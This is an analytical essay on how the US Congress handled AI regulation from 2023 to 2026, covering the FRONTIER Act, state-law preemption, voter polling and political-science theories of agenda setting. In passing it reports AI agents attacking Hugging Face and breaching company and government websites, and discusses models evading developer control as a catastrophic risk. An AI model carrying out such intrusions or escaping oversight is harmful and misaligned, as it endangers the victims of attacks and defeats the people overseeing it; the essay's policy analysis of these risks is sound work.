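Sponsors of AI bills spend effort answering the objection about the race with China before anyone raises it. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced their frontier-model bill in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes six sponsors, four of whom promised to protect innovation or American leadership. Answering the objection also affects what goes into a bill. Representative Scott Franklin defended this one by saying that it covered only a handful of companies and left start-ups alone.

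The same argument reduces the political capital needed to pass rules that would slow Chinese companies. Limits on selling advanced chips to China also regulate the AI industry, but Lau and colleagues report that both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding them to the annual defence bill. The China argument makes AI rules harder to pass only when they would slow American companies.

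### Preemption as payment

AI companies would accept some regulation in exchange for preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast cites an industry association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

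Republicans first tried to get preemption without offering much regulation in exchange. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, which needed only a simple majority. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. A later attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill avoids the need for separate floor time, but the provision still needs enough support to stay in the bill.

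President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can issue an executive order without the support of 60 senators, but courts can strike it down and the next president can cancel it.

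By 2026, supporters of preemption were offering more in exchange for it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that included preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Their proposal combined it with duties for frontier developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the move to strip out the moratorium in 2025, was working with the White House on a rival package that paired preemption with near-term protections, including children's online safety, age verification and protection for artists against digital copies of their voice and likeness. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described these talks as a sign that the Obernolte–Trahan proposal was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

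Congress can therefore offer preemption in exchange for rules on either kind of risk, but it can only do so once. After Congress frees companies from state laws in exchange for children's protections, they have less reason to accept audits of frontier models. This makes the two risks compete more directly than a crowded calendar does, because they would still compete if Congress had all the time it wanted.

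### The price of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit duties and the preemption would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

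The offer drove away people the sponsors needed. Three Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, opposed the preemption, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, including a Utah Republican whose own frontier-safety bill had died that year. Preemption didn't secure the Republican leadership's backing for the draft either. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise favoured preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, rather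 than to Obernolte.

The sponsors came back on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with a developer's size (Office of Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Which developers | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
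| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed outside body to assess safety continuously |

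The bill focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Breaking the reporting and audit rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. If the danger is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

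One clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make these emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it may make Trump's signature harder to get, because he would be giving up some of his own freedom to act.

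Section 9, on preemption, is narrower than the June version. It stops states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States can still protect children, and they keep their privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws where these govern the use of AI. By leaving most laws on near-term harms alone, the sponsors avoided a fight with the groups that defend them. But the section has no expiry date, so states would permanently lose the power to impose new duties in those three areas.

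These changes were some of the concessions the sponsors made, and they won the bill some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, now endorsed the bill, and Trahan told Capitol Releases that she had taken the group's criticisms seriously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but still opposed the preemption and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

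After the midterms, Democrats needed to offer less to pass a bill in the House. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaced Section 9 with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

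The rewrite should win back Democrats who objected to preemption, but it gives companies much less of what they wanted. A developer that already has to follow California's stricter rule gains little from a weaker federal minimum. Trahan's party also still needs Trump's signature and the votes of at least four Republican senators, support that Obernolte's name was supposed to help attract.

### One bill or two?

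In an invented example, a Senate leader has ten favours to give this session, such as committee seats or votes on colleagues' local projects. Winning over each undecided senator takes one favour. A bill on chatbots and children has 56 firm supporters, and the president wants one favour for signing it. A bill on frontier-model audits has 54, and he wants two.

Children's bill: (60 − 56) + 1 = 5

Frontier bill: (60 − 54) + 2 = 8

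The leader can afford either bill, but the pair costs 13. She could try bundling, which means putting both measures into one bill. Suppose senators who care most about children are willing to put up with audits, and the other way round. The combined bill then has 55 firm supporters, and the president negotiates once and asks for two favours:

(60 − 55) + 2 = 7

Now she can have both for less than the frontier bill would have cost alone. But if senators who dislike either half reject the whole, the combined bill might have only 47 firm supporters, and a president who now dislikes it more might want three favours:

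(60 − 47) + 3 = 16

That is more than the two bills would take separately. The leader also loses the children's bill, which she could have passed with five favours. Bundling saves capital when supporters of each half want it more than they want to avoid the other half. Even then, the bundle may still need more capital than she has. With 51 firm supporters and a president who wants two favours, it would take 11 favours, which is fewer than the 13 needed for separate bills but more than she has.

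Preemption fits into the same arithmetic. Suppose the leader adds it to the frontier bill. The president now signs for nothing and three senators join, but five others leave, so the bill has 52 firm supporters:

(60 − 52) + 0 = 8

Each vote still takes the same amount of political capital. She has gained the signature by giving up votes. In practice, the amount varies, because the last few senators know that the leader needs them and can ask for more.

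Obernolte and Trahan's package shows that bundling can slow legislation in committee but save time on the floor. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The research and education parts moved through the Science Committee that summer, while the FRONTIER Act waited for a hearing in Energy and Commerce. In September, Obernolte said the pieces could be put back together for a single floor vote in December. That would save floor time, but it would also make the package's popular research grants depend on the fight over preemption.

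## Which kind of risk wins the scarce place, and when?

A party leader who can push only one AI bill will usually gain more votes from one against near-term harms. The people it helps already exist and can vote for her at the next election. A bill against superintelligence risk protects everybody from something that may never happen, and voters won't notice if it works. In the summer and autumn of 2026, a series of incidents and warnings weakened the electoral advantage of addressing near-term harms.

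### Credit and blame

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumed for the sake of argument that members of Congress want only to be re-elected, and concluded that they would spend their time advertising their names, taking positions and claiming credit. To claim credit, a member has to convince voters that she personally got the government to do something they like. One legislator among 535 can rarely do that for a national law, so members prefer benefits that voters can trace to one person, such as a grant for a local hospital. Taking a position is easier, because voters reward the statement itself, whatever happens afterwards.

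The sponsor of a law on chatbots and children can claim a fair amount of credit. She can stand next to bereaved parents, name the product that harmed their child, and point to a changed setting on voters' phones before her term ends. The sponsor of a law on frontier-model audits can't name anyone the audits saved. Mayhew's account therefore predicts many speeches and bills about superintelligence, but little of the slow work of passing them. September 2026 seemed to fit that prediction, although the House had so few days left that even hard-working sponsors might have made no progress.

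Organised groups also represent people affected by near-term harms. Trade unions, parents' groups, artists' groups and civil rights organisations have members who vote and staff who already know the relevant committees. A law against superintelligence risk would protect people who mostly don't think about it, many of them not yet born. Donors can pay for campaigns on their behalf, as Anthropic did, but a member of Congress probably gives more attention to a room full of her constituents than to an advertisement.

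Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than getting credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians can avoid blame by dropping an unpopular position and joining its critics, which Weaver called jumping on the bandwagon. They had good reason to do this with data centres in 2026. PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* describes politicians from both parties distancing themselves from data centres while President Trump kept praising the jobs and taxes they bring. The Constitution bars Trump from another term, so he had less to fear from voters than the candidates did.

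### Why prevention earns few votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county, accounting for weather damage. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, yet the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness.

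The spending was not assigned at random, so presidents may have sent relief to counties where their support was already rising. The $15 figure also depends on how long the benefits last. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a rule against voice-cloning scams is prevention too. But people already lose money to these scams, so voters could in principle see the losses fall. Until 2026 there were hardly any recorded cases of AI systems escaping control, so a law against that risk had little to visibly reduce.

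Governments do sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs reconstructed how politicians in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States argued over pensions. He concluded that to make such decisions, politicians need enough electoral safety to survive the short-term cost, enough confidence that the policy will deliver its benefits, and institutions that let them overrule groups that don't want to pay. In 1997, for example, Canada's federal government and most of the provinces agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, and the governing party won an election a few months later.

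Electoral safety is less of a problem for frontier-model audits than for pensions, because the cost would fall on a few very large companies rather than on every worker. Uncertainty about the benefits is a bigger obstacle. Nobody can tell a senator how many catastrophes an audit will prevent, whereas an actuary can tell a minister what an extra percentage point of pension contributions will buy in 2050. The companies are also well organised and would have many opportunities to stop a bill in Congress.

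Congress has paid to prevent an unlikely catastrophe before. After astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, members pressed NASA to look for objects that might hit Earth. A 2005 law required the agency to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across within 15 years. The search was cheap by federal standards, no industry lost money from it, and members passed the requirement as part of a larger bill on NASA's programmes. Even this popular effort got less money than it needed, and NASA missed the deadline.

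### Which messages move people

Campaigners who worry about AI have tested which of its dangers would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. The researchers wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times:

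(15 × 4) ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

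The result probably overstates how well a campaign about jobs would work. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Also, nobody in the survey actually signed a petition.

Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme well. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Respondents picked the other two as best almost as often as worst. An awkward sentence about extinction could have lowered its theme's average in the same way. And since the scores are relative, messages in last place may still have moved some people.

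The researchers have a stake in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to persuade the public about AI risks. Their data support the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on everyday harms as a route to rules that would also limit catastrophes. But they think extinction is a serious danger, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last. They suggest that it did because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives, though they admit they have no direct experimental evidence for this. A ranking also can't show whether a warning about extinction makes people care less about jobs, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested separately.

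### What voters said in 2026

Polls from 2026 vary widely on how much AI matters to voters, mostly because their questions were different. The figures below come from Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Crowell & Moring.

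| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June, Puck | First and second choice from a list of issues | AI first for 1%, first or second for 4% |
| 24–28 September, AP-NORC (Labow) | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | How high the risk of various consequences of AI is | "High risk" of hacking 73%, of many lost jobs 65%, of human extinction 33% |
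| October, NBC News (Reason) | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| November, exit poll (Crowell & Moring) | How much the issue mattered to voters' choice for Congress | 56% a "crucial or major factor" |

How much the exit-poll figure shows about concern over AI depends on the question's wording. Crowell & Moring give the subject as "AI and data centers", while Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) give it as "AI data centers". CBS News adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. If the narrower wording is right, the 56% were mostly concerned about noise, water, land and electricity bills. But CBS News also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre in their community, so some voters may have treated data centres as a proxy for AI as a whole.

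The 3% and the 56% are compatible, because a voter can count data centres as a major factor and still name the cost of living as the country's most important issue. Higher electricity bills are also part of the cost of living. The lower number is useful to a leader setting the agenda because it reflects competition from other subjects. In another AP-NORC poll, taken from 8 to 12 October, 80% of registered voters wanted the next Congress to make living costs a top priority and 68% said the same of ending the war with Iran, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*.

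Superintelligence risk does best in polls that don't make people choose between concerns. In AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The Seismic survey did make people choose, and they chose other concerns over existential risk. Legislators with a crowded agenda also have to choose, so the Seismic result is the better guide to what they will feel pressed to do. "Human control" is also vague, since it could mean stopping a rogue superintelligence or having a person check a loan decision.

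Local votes gave politicians a clearer signal than polls did. Reason counted 41 local ballot initiatives on data centres, most of which proposed bans, pauses or tighter zoning, and voters sided against data centres in 39. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres.

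It's harder to show that the issue decided races for Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records it classed as favouring rapid AI adoption. But Republicans did badly in general, and Newsweek rated the average Republican in Congress as leaning in favour of data centres, so many of the losers would have had such records whatever caused their defeat. Reason also mentions advertising data in which Democrats who campaigned on data centres did worse than those who didn't. Its article suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats little to attack. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

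### Events, insiders and an open window

John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which examines why some subjects reach the agenda and others wait for years. He described problems, proposals and political conditions as three streams that mostly run separately. The streams meet, and a policy window opens, when officials see a pressing problem, someone has a proposal ready, and politicians are willing to act. Kingdon also noticed that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It has more effect when it confirms an existing worry or follows similar events.

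Such events can favour either kind of risk. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from 2021 to 2025 and found almost no interest in "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Earlier warnings about extinction had no comparable effect. Searches rise and fall with news coverage, as the researchers acknowledge, but Raine's death did lead people to search for AI regulation.

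In 2026, however, Congress showed much more alarm at a warning about future AI than at an attack that had already happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the attack killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of the company. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces the frenzy to a post on X on 8 September, in which Jacob Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone within the decade. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up his equity to leave. Two researchers who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

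On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

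The resignation caused more alarm than the actual attack, perhaps partly because it was easier to understand. A congressman can understand a researcher who says "this could kill us" without learning what Hugging Face does. Coxon had also given something up, which made it harder to accuse him of advertising his employer's products. And Kingdon would have expected the second shock to have more effect than the first, since the July attack had already made loss of control easier to believe. The order of events fits all three explanations, so it can't show which mattered most.

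Expert alarm doesn't persuade everyone. One senior committee Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Others may suspect Amodei of self-interest, because a large company can often afford rules that would hurt smaller rivals. But he was asking to slow a business he leads, and his support makes it harder for opponents to claim that only people ignorant of the technology want limits.

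By Kingdon's standard, the window was only partly open in September. The problem was clear and members had plenty of proposals, from the FRONTIER Act to Representative Ted Lieu's bill for a compulsory "kill switch", but the Republican leaders who controlled the floor were unwilling to act. According to Solender, Speaker Johnson planned to bring up a narrow bill on data centres the following week. He intended to give floor time to a near-term harm even when alarm about human extinction was at its height.

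Kingdon observed that policy windows often close once people feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in late September could have that effect. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and the accord allows him to say that the companies now police themselves.

### How an incident changes a politician's sums

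Events also change the blame a politician risks by doing nothing. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress fear punishment when voters can trace a bad outcome to something the member did. Since July 2026, it has been harder for a member who ignores a bill on frontier models to claim afterwards that nobody saw the danger coming.

Suppose a member has time to work on one bill. A law on chatbots and children would add 2 percentage points to her vote. Work on a frontier-model law would add nothing, but if an AI disaster happened before the next election and she had ignored the subject, voters would take away 20 points. She should switch to the frontier law if she thinks the chance of a disaster in that time is above 10%:

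2 ÷ 20 = 0.10

If she puts the chance at 1%, she expects to lose only 0.2 points by ignoring superintelligence risk, so she works on chatbots. An incident may raise her estimate to 5%, which is still below the 10% at which she would switch. But the incident also leaves a record of warnings that an opponent could use against her. If that doubles the penalty to 40 points, the threshold falls to 5%, and a little more bad news would lead her to work on superintelligence risk instead.

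The invented numbers leave out her conscience, which may matter more to her than either bill's effect on her vote. Fear of blame only motivates politicians to prevent disasters that voters would survive. A politician who thinks only about re-election has a reason to prevent a cyberattack on hospitals, but by that measure human extinction is no worse than losing the election. Fear of blame should therefore favour rules on cyberattacks and pathogens over rules on the most extreme scenarios.

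### National security as a way in

Describing AI as a security threat pushes attention in the same direction. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, majorities across party lines saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The parties differed more on extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans considered a high risk. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A sponsor who needs Republican votes can therefore gain some by talking about hackers and bioweapons instead of extinction.

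She may have to change the bill to match. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity because of the recent breaches by AI agents, and proposals include standards for using agents securely and liability for the companies behind them. Such rules would limit one way a system could get out of control, but they would do little about a company training a model far more capable than it can supervise.

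Security arguments can also change who counts as the threat. After the December hearings about Nvidia's chips and China, AP quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that the CEO's conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws. Her argument makes regulation sound patriotic, but a colleague who accepts the premise about China could just as easily conclude that American companies should go faster.

### Will the alarm last?

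In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs gave reasons to expect public alarm to fade, describing what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who assume that a determined effort will solve it. Gradually people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. Afterwards the issue gets less attention than at its peak but usually more than before the alarm, and agencies founded in the meantime keep operating.

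Downs thought this happened to problems that most people don't suffer from, that come from arrangements which benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that soon stop being exciting. Superintelligence risk fits the first two descriptions well. Nobody has yet suffered from a superintelligent system, while investors and millions of users gain from the race to build better AI. The risk is exciting now, but that could fade, since a fifth resignation will make less news than the first. New incidents could keep interest up. Pointer reports that by October, agents from major AI companies had breached the websites of private firms, research institutions and several government agencies.

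Energy costs and data centres fit Downs's description less well, because people live next to the buildings and pay the bills. Opposition also grew without any single dramatic event. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports 49% opposition in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 and 61% that summer. Most of this rise came before Coxon resigned, so the opposition probably doesn't depend on continued fear of superintelligence.

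By early December the stage of counting costs had begun. AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law or on whether it should preempt state rules. Activists and politicians, at least, showed little sign yet of boredom. Senator Sanders told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that experts say people can't control. A new group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But people who have just raised money for a campaign would carry on for a while even if the public had lost interest, so answers to a repeat of AP-NORC's September question would be better evidence of public interest.

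Downs also didn't say how long his cycle lasts, so three months of sustained attention can't refute it. He expected concern about the environment to decline slowly, partly because campaigners could blame pollution on a small group of rich and powerful villains. AI campaigners have an even smaller group of companies to blame, with better-known chief executives.

Timing is the practical difficulty for supporters of frontier-model rules. Members made their promises in September 2026, and many Democrats told Solender they would act in 2027 if they won a majority. They won, but the new Congress doesn't meet until about four months after the panic began. If Downs is right, members will learn what the rules cost as public interest falls. Supporters would then do well to ask first for something that survives a loss of interest, such as a new testing agency, because Congress would have to make a decision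 to cut its staff later.

### When each kind of risk should win

Near-term harms should usually win when voters' reactions decide what politicians do. They are most likely to win close to an election, when legislators want a result they can show, and when the harm has identifiable victims in many districts. It also helps if leaders can pass a narrow bill without reopening the wider argument about AI. Children's safety and electricity costs meet these conditions better than algorithmic bias does. Many victims of bias never find out that a program rejected them, and messages about inequality also did poorly in the Seismic survey.

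Superintelligence risk needs more conditions to hold at once than present harms do. Its best chance comes soon after a frightening but survivable incident, if respected insiders confirm the danger, a bill is already written, and the leaders who control the floor want to act. In September 2026, all of these were in place except the leaders' willingness to act. The start of a new Congress is also a better time than the end, because the next election is far off and members are freer to work on something that earns them little credit.

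Superintelligence risk can also win where few voters are watching. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public pays little attention to an issue. Inside an agency or a defence committee, a few worried experts may have more influence than a million people worried about their jobs. This could explain why the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 concentrated on future models. But a president's advisers can change, and low public attention also helps companies that want no rules at all.

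Some outcomes in 2027 would be evidence against this account. If another serious breach happens in the spring and Congress still passes only a law on data centres or children's safety, focusing events matter less than Kingdon thought, or the president's opposition matters more. If Congress passes strict rules for frontier models after a quiet year and just before the 2028 election, voters reward prevention more than Healy and Malhotra found. Without another incident, Congress is more likely to act on children's safety and electricity costs than on frontier models.

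## What did the US Congress do with AI between 2023 and 2026?

From 2023 to early December 2026, Congress passed one prominent law against a near-term AI harm, the spread of fake sexual images. It passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Control of both the Senate and the presidency changed parties during that time. If lack of time explains this record, it should explain failures under both parties, and both in 2023, when people were calm, and in September 2026, when they were alarmed.

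### Nine closed meetings and a roadmap

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, decided to educate senators about AI before asking them to vote on AI legislation. Between September and December he and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company heads, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. The first forum was a general discussion, and the second covered innovation. Five dealt mainly with near-term harms: jobs, high-stakes uses such as health care and policing, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The eighth covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", and the ninth covered national security.

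By this count, five sessions covered near-term harms and one covered superintelligence risk. Still, the Senate's leaders had put loss of control on the agenda almost three years before the panic of 2026. The forums took up attention and staff time but hardly any floor time, because senators could attend without delaying votes.

The four senators published a "roadmap" in May 2024. According to WFTV, a Florida television station, it recommended at least $32 billion of federal spending to develop AI and safeguards for it. The senators mostly asked existing committees to write the bills. They also asked the committees to define artificial general intelligence and assess how likely its dangers were. They didn't say which bill should come first, so the Senate had studied both kinds of risk without choosing between them.

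Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed after the forums. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the forums' secrecy was partly to blame, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, and had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

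Secrecy was probably a minor cause at most, because Congress also held open hearings on AI that year. At one in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should license the most capable models, but Congress passed no licensing law. Hickok and Rotenberg's criticism of the roadmap's contents is stronger. They say the roadmap had little on safeguards and mentioned data centres once, although data centres became the AI issue that voters complained about most in 2026.

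### What became law

Most of the AI measures Congress enacted were small parts of much larger bills. These were the main measures up to the end of 2025.

| Law | What it does about AI | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act, December 2024 | Declares that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Catastrophe, but without superintelligence |
| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes; gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request | Near-term harm |
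| Budget act, July 2025 | Provides $150 million to prepare government scientific data for AI models | None; it promotes AI |
| Defence act, December 2025 | Restricts American investment in Chinese AI; tells the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence | Competition with China; superintelligence as a subject for study |

Only the Take It Down Act was a separate law, and it nearly passed as part of a larger one. The Senate passed an earlier version without objection in December 2024, and party leaders put it into a large year-end spending bill. After Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the bill for its length and cost, leaders cut it to the essentials, removing the provision on intimate images along with dozens of unrelated measures. The new Congress had to start again. The Senate passed the Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House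 passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

Passing the Take It Down Act used up little political capital. Teenage victims had spoken publicly about their experiences, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and several of the largest platforms supported it. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, but they persuaded few members of Congress.

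Bills on other near-term harms were less successful. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills about AI in elections. Some Republicans objected that the bills would restrict political speech, and none became law. Having clear victims in every district was evidently not enough when a bill also touched on an existing partisan dispute.

After Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, the main argument over AI was whether to stop the states from regulating it. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the proposed moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety, but she backed out less than a day later, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She saw Congress's failure to act as a reason to leave the states free to regulate. "This body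 has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, citing online privacy as an example.

### Four days in September

When members returned on 14 September 2026, the House had four legislative days left. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had made superintelligence a widely discussed topic at the Capitol. Schumer, by then the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports that senators were also working on a bipartisan bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but nobody had published its text.

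The next day, Republican leaders explained why they didn't expect a vote. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to the short work period and other legislative priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the majority leader, was writing an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He called it the "right approach" but doubted it would get any traction "with everything going on right now".

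Thune decides what the Senate takes up, but he had doubts about his own bill, partly because time was short. He and Klobuchar also hadn't released the text, although it built on a bill of theirs that a committee had approved in 2024. The earlier bill would have required companies to report on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee and was working on the new version, said the question was whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the talks. She opposed light rules for industry and any weak federal standard that displaced state laws.

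Senate Republicans also held their weekly policy lunch that day, and several senators told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth. A lunch takes no floor time, so the crowded calendar can't explain the lack of discussion. Senators may have had more pressing things to talk about. They may also have wanted to avoid an argument, because Trump had written a day earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

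### The kill switch and the 100th senator

Several bills to prevent loss of control over AI were already circulating. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangerous failures, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to make sure it continued. The government had started a voluntary security review of new models in August, though its terms were unclear.

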